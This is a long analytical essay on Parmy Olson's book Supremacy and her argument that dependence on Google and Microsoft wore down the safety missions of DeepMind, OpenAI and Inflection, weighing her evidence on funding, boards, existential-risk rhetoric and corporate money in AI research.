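# Parmy Olson's argument that Big Tech's power wore down the safety missions of AI labs

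## Who Parmy Olson is and what she argues

Parmy Olson is a London-based technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. Her book *Supremacy* (2024) is a history of DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies that set out to build artificial intelligence as capable as a human. Their founders promised to develop it safely and for everyone's benefit. Olson argues that the cost of the work made them dependent on Google and Microsoft, and that this dependence, more than the founders' character, weakened their commitment to that promise.

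Olson came to the subject as a reporter. At Forbes she covered Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp, and at the Wall Street Journal she investigated companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. According to her biography on Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America, she was also the first to report DeepMind's secret effort to break away from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised the Journal's story that DeepMind's managers had asked for a partial spinout or a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had ended the talks in late April 2021. In *The Race for AI Supremacy* (2024), an interview with Justin Hendrix for the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, Olson gave the episode as one of her reasons for writing a book.

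St. Martin's Press published *Supremacy* in September 2024. That December it won the £30,000 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award, as Roush (2024) reported in *Bloomberg's Olson wins FT's Business Book of the Year*. A Lithuanian edition of Olson's *Supremacy* (2025) followed. The book's first half follows two founders, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. A middle section covers the ethics of AI research, and Olson described the last quarter to Keen as "almost like a polemic". She has continued to work on the theme since. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, interviewed her about funding pressure and the troubles of safety teams in *From Research Labs to Product Companies* (2025), and she was still writing her column in November 2026.

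### The terms and the two founders

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, including Olson's own. She described AGI to Hendrix as AI as capable as the human brain and to Keen as AI that surpasses it. An AI lab here means an organisation that builds the most capable AI models. Engineers train such a model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and then need more chips to serve its users. People in the field call these chips and the data centres that house them computing power. Most of it belongs to a few companies known as Big Tech, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A lab's safety mission is its stated promise to develop AI safely and for general benefit, together with the boards and rules that are supposed to hold it to that promise.

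Sam Altman grew up in St. Louis, dropped out of Stanford and rose through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that funds and coaches startups. He co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit. He has said AGI will bring "abundance", by which he means more wealth for everyone.

Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy in London who later designed video games and earned a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He wanted to use AGI to make scientific discoveries and told his engineers to measure success by Nobel Prizes. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

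### The argument in five steps

Olson makes her case mainly by telling a story. The numbered version here is reconstructed from the book's prologue, her interviews and her short summary of the book, and some steps are closer to her wording than others.

1. Advanced AI needs money, computing power and talent that few companies have. This is almost exactly what she writes in Olson's *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a five-point digest of the book for the Next Big Idea Club. Talent gets the most vivid treatment. Before the sale to Google, she told Keen, larger companies were offering DeepMind's scientists two or three times their pay. Afterwards the advantage changed sides. In a passage of the book that Outlook Business published as Olson's *Book Extract*, Hassabis emails OpenAI's leaders to remind them that he can outbid them for engineers. Google's money had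 rescued one lab and made independence dearer for the next. The sums have since grown enormously: in Olson (2026), *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, she writes of trillions of dollars going into data centres, and doubts that businesses are taking up AI agents fast enough to justify it.

2. A lab that depends on such a company gives up control. In the prologue Olson writes that both founders began by thinking Google and Microsoft should not have full control of AI, and that both ended by handing it over. Her British publisher, Pan Macmillan, describes the bargain as money in exchange for "the most powerful seats at the table". But she is telling the story of two labs, and the general rule is a reconstruction. It also runs together two things that can come apart, needing a company's money and taking its orders. One anecdote in the book cuts the other way. As net.wars' review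 of *Supremacy* (2024) recounts it, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was furious to learn that his company's 5,000 AI employees lagged well behind fewer than 200 people at OpenAI. A backer in that position needs the lab too, and the lab can bargain.

3. The company pursues profit and growth. No reconstruction is necessary here. The companies "are optimizing for profit and growth, not for societal benefit", she told Hendrix, and they answer only to shareholders. Her word to Keen for what the labs became is "product arms". What profit makes a company do is less simple. By Olson's own account to Keen, Google had chatbots of its own before ChatGPT and kept them back, partly because people might use them in place of its search engine, which brings in advertising money, and partly because a chatbot that said something toxic could hurt its reputation. For several years, then, commercial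 interest made Google cautious. It became hasty when a competitor moved first.

4. The labs' own boards, and the public rules around them, were too weak to resist. Olson calls the founders' ethics boards "flimsy" and "a whitewash". She is less consistent about how they failed. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, and she told Keen that the board never came into being; in the 2021 story that Singh summarised, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. A board that does not exist and a board without independent members are different faults, with different remedies. "Whitewash" also suggests a cover-up, which fits badly with her opinion of the founders. As for public rules, in 2024 she counted the European Union's AI Act, not yet fully in force, as the only law regulating AI. Joining private boards and public law in a single step is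 a reconstruction; she treats them side by side.

5. Attention to AGI and human extinction draws money and scrutiny away from present harms and corporate power. Half of this is in the prologue. There Olson writes that talk of utopia or the end of civilisation distracts people from more insidious dangers, and names the spread of racism and the possible collapse of whole creative industries. She then turns at once to the companies behind the technology, so it is fair to infer that corporate power is among the things she thinks people overlook. The claim about money is harder to find in her account of the book. When she talked to Keen about research funding, her complaint was that Big Tech pays for academic AI research, and that researchers therefore measure capability and neglect fairness. That is a point about corporate money and would hold even if nobody worried about extinction. Joshua Huminski,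 reviewing the book for Diplomatic Courier, attributes the distraction to the founders themselves: their eyes are so fixed on the far future that they do not see what their products do now.

Olson concludes that the labs' safety missions faded regardless of what the founders intended, and that the companies need outside oversight. In her summary of the book, she calls the lack of oversight the biggest problem in AI. The remedies she favours include European regulation and a breakup of Google.

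Olson's conclusion about the missions depends on a chain of claims about scarce resources, dependence, the profit motive and weak boards, and it fails if any of them is wrong. The claim about extinction is less essential. It helps to explain why outsiders were slow to object, but a reader could reject it and still accept everything Olson says about how the labs lost their independence.

### What she thinks of the founders

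Olson told both Hendrix and Keen that she saw no Machiavellian intent in Altman or Hassabis, and she compares Big Tech's pull on them to gravity. She admitted to Keen that some readers found her "quite kind to the founders". She says the book is really about control, and that she would have called it *Governance* if anyone would buy a book with that title.

Olson is harder on Altman and Hassabis in print. The prologue of *Supremacy* speaks of naivety and ego as well as idealism, and describes two men who each wanted to get ahead. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's closing lines, which place them among the many inventors who "tweaked their ideals" to keep up with rivals and gain power. She faults them for ambition rather than deceit, and ambition matters more to her argument than the image of gravity suggests. A lab needs billions of dollars' worth of chips only if it has already decided to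 build AGI before others do. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Altman believed that it was in humanity's interest for OpenAI to create the technology as soon as possible, and that belief led him to Microsoft. On this account, the mission itself helped make OpenAI dependent. Gravity also poorly describes Google's refusal to let DeepMind go, since executives made that decision and could have made a different one.

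Olson told Hendrix that both men's early worries were about corporate control of AI and "not about killer robots". But in the extract from her book, Altman turns down a dinner with Hassabis around 2017 because, he says, Hassabis seems unconcerned about the existential risks (the dangers of human extinction or permanent loss of control) that Altman was trying to prevent. This may have been an excuse to avoid a rival, but even as an excuse it suggests that fear of the technology and fear of its owners were mixed together from early on.

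Huminski raises a more awkward doubt about whether the founders' grand ambitions were ever real or a convenient fiction. If they were a fiction, Big Tech had no ideals to wear down. The best evidence against him is that DeepMind's leaders worked with lawyers for years to try to get out of Google, which they would be unlikely to do for ideals they didn't hold.

### Inevitable, or only hard to resist?

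The prologue compares the two men with Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse, who fought in the nineteenth century over whose system would deliver electricity. Westinghouse's standard won, but Olson says the real winner was a corporation, General Electric. The story's moral can be read in two ways, and Olson's argument about AI has the same ambiguity.

On the strong reading of Olson's argument, any lab that aimed at AGI would have lost its mission, whoever ran it and whatever its charter said, because Big Tech owned the money and the computing power. On the weaker reading, the pressure was heavy, but a lab could have resisted it with, for example, a tighter contract, a different backer, or a willingness to go more slowly.

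Olson leans towards the strong reading in the Tech Policy Press interview. When Hendrix asked whether the labs could ever have kept their ethical vision, Olson replied that "maybe that would've always been the inevitable outcome". She writes in the prologue that holding to ethical principles inside the bubbles of Big Tech and Silicon Valley is practically impossible. The book's comparison of Hassabis and Altman also supports this reading. Hassabis ran a hierarchical company in which scientists with doctorates were the stars, while Altman ran a loose one full of engineers and former startup founders. If two such different men, an ocean apart, reached the same outcome, the cause was probably something they shared.

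But she hedged her answer to Hendrix heavily. She "almost" felt it was so, "in the world that we currently live", and she allowed that in some parallel universe the founders had managed to set up responsible oversight. On her account, then, the outcome depended on conditions in the industry at the time, and laws and courts can change such conditions. If she thought otherwise, she would have little reason to hope for a breakup of Google. The book's closing lines also describe people choosing to tweak their ideals.

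Two cases cannot settle the matter, especially since Olson picked them because they led the field. A lab that turned down Big Tech's money and stayed small would not have been in the book, even if it had kept its mission. The strong reading is therefore easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that no lab can both stay at the front of the race and keep its mission. A single lab that took the money, stayed at the front and could still refuse its backer on safety grounds would refute that claim. The weaker reading predicts that labs under similar financial pressure will fare differently depending on their contracts, legal form and leaders.

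## How DeepMind, OpenAI and Inflection came under the control or influence of larger companies

Google bought DeepMind. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and in 2024 it hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller lab, without buying either company. Olson has used all three cases to support her argument. DeepMind fits it best, while OpenAI's recent history fits it less well than her columns suggest.

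### DeepMind's sale to Google

DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, struggled to raise money in Britain, but Olson said on Keen On America that they sold the company because they feared losing staff. They had hired many of the best researchers in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, shortly before Facebook, Google and Microsoft decided they wanted the same people. Hassabis concluded that DeepMind would not reach AGI without a large company's money.

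DeepMind's founders had some choice of buyer. Olson told Hendrix that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and an early investor in DeepMind, offered Tesla stock, which the founders turned down. Facebook offered $800 million, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not agree to the ethics board the founders wanted. The board would have some independent members and would take legal control of AGI if DeepMind ever built it. Google agreed to the board and bought DeepMind in 2014. By Olson's figures, it paid $650 million, $150 million less than Facebook had offered. The founders may have accepted less partly because Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, also firmly believed in AGI.

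Page mattered more than the board. He trusted Hassabis, and for several years Google funded DeepMind and left it to its research. This fits poorly with Olson's claim that labs lose control when they depend on a larger company, because DeepMind was almost entirely dependent on Google. But its freedom depended on Page's goodwill. When Page stepped down, Hassabis lost his connection to the top of the company and had no working board to turn to instead.

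### The talks about leaving Google

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, with room for separate businesses such as the self-driving car company Waymo. Executives told DeepMind's founders that they could have the same kind of independence. The founders spent years with lawyers designing something between a charity and a UN agency, which Olson, talking to Hendrix, called a "global interest corporation". They approached figures such as Barack Obama and Al Gore about joining its board, and some of those they asked agreed. They flew the whole staff to Scotland to announce the plan.

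Olson also reports that Google signed a term sheet promising the new organisation $15 billion over ten years. A term sheet lists the main terms of a deal before the final contract, and it usually does not oblige either party to complete the deal. Google did not complete this one, and in April 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over. Olson says most of them were very disappointed.

Olson told Keen that DeepMind's ethics board "never actually happened", but according to Mallaby (2026) it met once, in August 2015. Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on "unprecedented access", its publisher says. The two accounts are close, since a single meeting could not have provided real oversight, but in Mallaby's the board failed after it had started work.

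Mallaby describes a proposed nine-member board for the independent company, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. Neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a vote alone, so the outside members would have settled any dispute between them, and the lab could have overruled Google even while Google paid for it.

Olson assumed that Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page, was behind the refusal, but she told Keen that she did not know. In Mallaby's account, the reason was Pichai's objection that AI was central to Google's products. Olson's argument predicts this kind of commercial motive. It implies that a lab like DeepMind makes its own independence less likely as its research becomes more useful to its owner.

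Google later drew DeepMind closer, and by late 2024 the lab was managing the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab day to day, reports directly to Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026).

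*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that nobody pushed him out, which counts against reading the change as the last stage of a takeover. He took little satisfaction in being a technology executive and wanted to be a scientist. His reasons still lend some support to Olson's description of the labs as "product arms", since the job he no longer enjoyed was running Google's AI models and its consumer AI strategy.

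### How far $15 billion would have gone

DeepMind's $15 billion endowment, spread evenly over ten years, would have been $1.5 billion a year. That was generous at the time, since Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was $1 billion in total. It is small compared with Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, which Fortune put at up to $205 billion in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). DeepMind's annual allowance would have been about 0.7% of that, and the whole endowment would cover 27 days of spending at that rate.

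The comparison is rough because capital spending pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, and Alphabet's assets serve its search engine, YouTube and cloud customers as well as DeepMind. But the endowment would have had to cover salaries too, which capital spending mostly excludes. If only a tenth of Alphabet's planned spending were for DeepMind's work, a figure chosen for illustration, that would be $20.5 billion in one year, more than the lab would have received in ten years.

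An independent DeepMind would therefore probably have had to go back to investors well before the ten years were up, or stop trying to build the largest models. Albergotti reports that capital spending has pushed even Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after operating expenses and these investments, below zero for the first time since the company went public in 2004. This is strong evidence for Olson's claim about scarce resources, and most of it dates from after she wrote her book.

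### OpenAI and Microsoft

Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because Google had bought DeepMind and Musk did not want one company to control AGI. They intended OpenAI to have no obligations to investors. That plan did not last long, and Musk and OpenAI disagree about who abandoned it first. In response to a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI said that he and the others agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would come next, and that the talks ended when they refused to give him full control. According to Musk's court filing, he wanted the lab to stay "essentially philanthropic". If OpenAI is right, its founders agreed on a for-profit structure about two years before Microsoft invested, so Microsoft cannot have persuaded them to adopt it.

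Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and stopped funding the lab. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* recounts how Altman, facing huge bills for computing power, created a "capped-profit" company with Microsoft as a minority owner. Its investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* explains that the nonprofit's board kept ultimate control and had a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders. Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024. According to the Fletcher School, the cap on Microsoft's profits was 100 times its initial investment, or $100 billion, and it had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

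In a history of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the lab's explanation. OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, but that this would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The deal was supposed to protect OpenAI from commercial pressure, and as a safeguard, Microsoft's rights would stop at AGI. That safeguard was difficult to apply because somebody had to decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI became a product company anyway when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the AGI clause ended in April 2026.

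In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had no vote on the board, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Microsoft's influence that week came from its ability to hire an entire lab at short notice. The employees also had influence, and Obsolete points out that they had billions of dollars in equity at stake. OpenAI had created that equity when it set up a company to raise money, which left a board with a duty to humanity governing people with a large financial interest in the business.

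When Musk sued in 2024, he called OpenAI a "de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. Olson (2024), in *Elon Musk Is Right About OpenAI's Hypocrisy*, welcomed the lawsuit for drawing attention to the "humanitarian posturing" of AI businesses. Her later reporting indicates that "subsidiary" was too strong a word, since subsidiaries do not usually spend years bargaining with their parents for the right to use other suppliers. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's $100 billion MS pact could blur its 'mission' further*, wrote that OpenAI had spent the better part of two years seeking more freedom from Microsoft. She thought Microsoft probably had more bargaining power, and wrote that it had been advertising its own independence by releasing its own AI models and buying technology from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

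In the same sentence, Olson said that OpenAI also wanted freedom from the "stiff founding principles" that had let its board remove Altman. This is a problem for her larger argument. If dependence on Big Tech weakens a lab's safety mission, a lab that loosens its ties to Big Tech should find the mission easier to keep, but OpenAI tried to loosen those ties and its founding principles at the same time.

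Other investors help to explain why. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit company, according to the Fletcher School. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, promised $30 billion in March 2025, with an option to cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not convert. Olson describes SoftBank's terms in a May 2025 column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), but adds that it was apparently willing to pay in full even if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This pressure came from investors who wanted a return on their money, and a lab could face it without taking money from Big Tech.

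### Who controls OpenAI now

That May, OpenAI had announced that its nonprofit would stay in charge but that the company would probably remove its cap on profits. Olson dismissed the plan, writing, "Altman has changed the lipstick, but the pig looks the same." Without a cap, she argued, OpenAI had every reason to release AI systems faster and with less care for safety, security and fairness.

The restructuring went through in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a stake in the business worth about $130 billion by OpenAI's valuation. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* quotes a statement by the board's chair, Bret Taylor, that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". On paper, Olson's fear that investors would take over did not come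 true.

OpenAI's foundation and the company share all but one of their board members, The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported. If the foundation's directors ever need to overrule the company's board on safety grounds, most of them will be overruling a board they also sit on. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) concluded that the new nonprofit would be rich but have fewer guardrails for holding the business to its mission.

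Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but it kept long-term access to the technology and received a large block of shares. Fortune (2025) judged that it held on to most of what it had valued in the partnership. OpenAI also committed to buying $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which is about 19 times the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by 2024. Microsoft therefore has its own reasons to keep OpenAI happy. OpenAI has since spread its spending, and by April 2026 Altman was planning to spend more than $600 billion renting servers from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Microsoft has a great deal of influence over OpenAI, but it cannot give orders to OpenAI the way Pichai can to DeepMind.

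The $600 billion figure comes from ThePrint's *OpenAI has just the right person to curb its wild spending* (2026), a reprint of Olson's April column. She writes that a nonprofit board still controls OpenAI, but that its new members are pressing the company harder for returns. They had been asking Altman hard questions about data-centre deals while OpenAI missed its revenue and user targets. Olson sided with them and with the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, who thought the company was moving too fast towards going public.

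In 2025 Olson warned that investors would make OpenAI hurry, but in 2026 directors who were thinking about investors wanted it to spend more slowly. Nothing in the column suggests that the directors had safety in mind, but their position does show that the profit motive can slow a lab down, as it did when Google held back its chatbots. Olson ends the column by asking what would be good for OpenAI's future shareholders, which is itself a sign of how much the company has changed.

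Musk's lawsuit might have settled whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. In her April column, Olson cited Bloomberg Intelligence's view that OpenAI had a fair chance of losing. By late May the court had dismissed the case, "but only on technical grounds", according to *The big winner in Elon Musk’s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft — hypocrisy* (2026), an opinion piece in Computerworld. The dismissal left OpenAI's 2025 structure in place, but it is little evidence of whether the company kept its promise to its original donors.

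### Inflection

Early in 2024, Inflection seemed to have the money to compete. Suleyman had started it with Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman after leaving Google. It had raised $1.3 billion in a single round, obtained thousands of Nvidia's chips and built its own model from scratch. Olson thought it was on track to overtake the free version of ChatGPT. Inflection was also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In March 2024, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the employees left to join Microsoft, one of Inflection's investors.

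People now call this a hire-and-license deal, in which a large company hires most of a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. In a column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, Olson called it "a clever sleight of hand" at a time when antitrust regulators were watching Big Tech closely. She also argued more generally that AI's builders start with humanitarian aims and find themselves in a system with "only one logical outcome", enriching the established technology companies.

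Her evidence for that lesson is weaker than it looks. She guesses that much of the $1.3 billion came as cloud credits, meaning prepaid use of a company's data centres. If so, Inflection had less cash than it seemed to have, and using up the credits would have left it dependent on Microsoft. Suleyman had admitted that the company lacked a business model, but Olson points out that plenty of startups survive for years without one.

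Olson also suggests that joining Microsoft "may have been the plan all along". Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and had brokered the meetings that led to its investment in OpenAI. If he and his co-founders had always intended to end up at Microsoft, then no outside force wore down Inflection's mission, and the case counts against her argument. She does not choose between the two explanations.

Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation made little difference. That status imposes duties on directors when they make decisions for the company, but it does not stop employees from resigning, and employees are most of what a buyer wants from an AI lab. Suleyman already knew how such arrangements fail, because he had tried to set up an independent ethics council for AI at DeepMind.

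### Whether the founders could have refused

Mallaby's book has the best evidence that DeepMind's founders had a way to leave Google. During the years of talks, they planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman, who later co-founded Inflection, pledged $1 billion. Hassabis avoided a legal fight with Google. On this evidence, DeepMind stayed inside Google partly because its chief executive would not risk leaving, a decision that Olson's image of gravity leaves out.

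But Google owned DeepMind, including its contracts and technology. The founders could have resigned, and some researchers might have followed, but they could not have taken DeepMind's code or computers. The investors' $5 billion would have gone to a new company that had to repeat years of work and perhaps face legal action from Google. At $1.5 billion a year, the amount Google had once agreed to provide, the money would have lasted three years and four months. Hassabis's caution therefore looks reasonable, and the objection that he had a real alternative in 2021 is not very persuasive.

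DeepMind was still independent in 2014, and its founders had already turned down $800 million. They could have refused to sell at all, but they would have lost some of their researchers to richer companies and reached AGI later or not at all. OpenAI's founders had a similar choice in 2019, when they could have remained a small research nonprofit. Both groups chose otherwise because they wanted to be first, and they did so before Google or Microsoft had the power to decide for them.

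## Existential risk, effective altruism and who pays for research on AI's harms

The people racing to build AGI have also said that it might kill everyone. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics reply that these executives don't believe their own warnings. Others say that the warnings are good for business, or that they take attention and money away from harm AI is already doing. People often treat these criticisms as one, but each can be true without the others. A sincere warning can still help a company, for example. Olson argues that the warnings crowd out other concerns. She only hints that they help the companies, and she mostly treats them as sincere.

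### What Olson says about belief

When Hendrix asked Olson whether the men building AGI were conjuring up a new religion, she answered "100%". One of her sources, a former effective altruist who grew up Southern Baptist, called AGI "rapture for nerds". A former executive remembered DeepMind managers saying they probably needn't worry about raising money, because AGI would abolish the economy. Olson says they fully believed it. She uses the comparison with religion to criticise their judgement, and it only works if they are sincere. The comparison is also more about their hopes than their fears, since nobody in these anecdotes is afraid of extinction.

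Olson wrote about fear more directly in two columns on Elon Musk. In *Musk's AI nightmares could blunt Trump's tech ambitions* (2024), which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, she wrote that Musk feared AI so deeply that it ended his friendship with Larry Page. She expected him to put "ideology and ego" before money. She also predicted that if Donald Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, he would replace it with something similar.

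Trump repealed the order in January 2025, and Musk did not object. Olson (2025) wrote in *Musk's abrupt silence on AI concerns is deafening* that if Musk "truly believed" his concerns about AI, he would have advised Trump to keep the existing system. His silence is weak evidence that he did not believe them, because he may have feared AI but wanted influence more. Olson's conclusion allows for this, since she wrote that a billionaire can set apocalyptic concerns aside for political convenience. She says something similar about Altman and Hassabis and their ideals.

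Altman's record also suggests that he believed what he said. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI product to sell, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when he had a very successful AI product, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. If the warnings had been marketing, we would expect him to have emphasized them more as the business grew.

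Olson says little about whether the warnings help the companies. She told Hendrix that Altman leans towards controversy so that he can "inoculate himself" against later challenges. According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Supremacy*, she adds in the book that people worried about extinction often pushed for minimal regulation when they spoke to Congress. She doesn't accuse anyone of inventing a danger in either passage, but the Los Angeles Times's reviewer, Hiltzik, does. Hiltzik writes in *A new book chronicles the battle over AI* that the warnings "are really meant to distract us" from nearer commercial threats, such as AI developers' use of copyrighted work.

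### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

AI ethics research deals with harms from systems already in use, such as bias, misinformation and exploited labour. AI safety research tries to keep AI systems under control, including future ones more capable than people. Olson's main example of the obstacles ethics researchers faced involves a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote it with colleagues including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team. The title describes a language model as a system that strings likely words together without understanding them. The paper warned that ever larger models could reinforce stereotypes, spread misinformation and use a lot of energy.

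In her digest of the book, Olson writes that "Google fired two of those scientists," meaning Gebru and Mitchell. She concludes that anyone who doubted that bigger was better was forced out.

Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, gave a different account. He said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before it was due, although the company asked for two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Gebru had set conditions for staying that Google would not meet, so the company accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had not resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

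Both women had left Google before the authors presented the paper in March 2021, although Olson told Hendrix that the firings came a few months after it. The correction helps her case, because Google was objecting to a draft that it did not want its employees to publish. Its complaint about Mitchell's handling of files, even if accurate, does not explain that objection. Reuters also reported, from internal documents, that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research.

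But the dispute is poor evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It happened more than two years before the 2023 warnings, and Google's stated objections had nothing to do with extinction. It fits better with Olson's claim that a company puts its products first.

### Company money in academic research

Olson also writes that the number of academic papers with ties to companies like Google and Microsoft more than tripled in a decade, "reaching 66 percent in 2022". The figure almost certainly comes from Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and recorded the authors' employers and stated funding sources. The share with ties to Big Tech rose from 21% in 2008/09 to 66% in 2018/19.

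The paper was published in 2022, but its data stop in 2019. The 66% figure covers a few dozen very highly cited papers, including some by the companies' own staff. It also combines funding with employment, and falls to 47% if only the authors' employers are counted.

Highly cited papers are an unusual sample. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), an analysis of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences, reports that papers funded by Big Tech are cited more, which would make Big Tech look more common among the most cited papers than in the field as a whole. Company researchers still appear on only a small minority of all AI articles in the OpenAlex database, according to Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*. Olson could fairly answer that most of those articles have little influence and that the famous ones set the direction of the field. Her number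 would still support her point if it were described as a figure for highly cited papers.

As section 1 described, Olson also complains that corporate money leads researchers to measure capability and neglect fairness. She is right about the neglect. Of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read, one discussed possible negative effects and another mentioned them. But their sample includes papers from 2008 and 2009, when ties to Big Tech were about a third as common as they later became, and harms were neglected just as much in those papers. Researchers were ignoring social harms before Big Tech funding became common, although the funding may have given them less reason to stop.

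The comparison with Big Tobacco, which Olson attributes to "some academics", goes back to Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compared technology companies' funding of universities with cigarette makers' efforts to shape research on smoking. According to *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023), the Abdallas found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. These ties do not prove that a company shaped the conclusions, but they do mean that the people studying the harm often have a connection to the companies that may be causing it.

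Funding from outside the industry would solve only part of this problem. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies also generate and control the data that researchers need. Even a university with plenty of public money cannot study how people use a chatbot if the company that runs it won't share its records.

### The gap between ethics and safety funding

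Olson's book compares the budgets of the two fields. According to Shortform, European Digital Rights, a network that campaigns against facial recognition and biased algorithms, had $2.2 million to spend in 2023, and the AI Now Institute in New York had under $1 million. In AI safety, the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin gave $25 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Open Philanthropy, the charity of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $11 million to a centre at Berkeley and $5 million to the Center for AI Safety.

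The funding gap is large, but perhaps smaller than the book suggests. The net.wars review reads the book as saying that ethicists have 1% or less of the funding of those working on superintelligence. Techdirt's *2023*, which is hostile to the safety movement, puts effective altruist spending on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $50 million a year, and the two ethics groups' budgets alone equal about 6% of it. This estimate is rough because donors probably gave more in the later years and European Digital Rights does not work only on AI. Olson may also have been comparing something narrower.

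Even an accurate ratio would not show that one field took money from the other. Moskovitz and Buterin gave to safety because they worried about extinction, and there is no sign that they would otherwise have funded campaigns against facial recognition. Ethics groups mostly have other donors. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

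### Effective altruism at OpenAI and Anthropic

Many of the safety donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each unit of money or effort. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) traces it to Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics, Nick Bostrom's studies of threats to humanity and early research on AI's long-term effects. The movement's aim can justify work on AI as well as charity, because if future people matter as much as living ones, and there could be a great many of them, even a slightly lower chance of extinction is worth a lot. In *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein presents Karnofsky as the person who best represents both sides of the movement. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply, and then Open Philanthropy, which also paid for more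 speculative work.

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, who had helped govern an effective altruist charity, were two of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. The board, however, said it dismissed him for his lack of candour.

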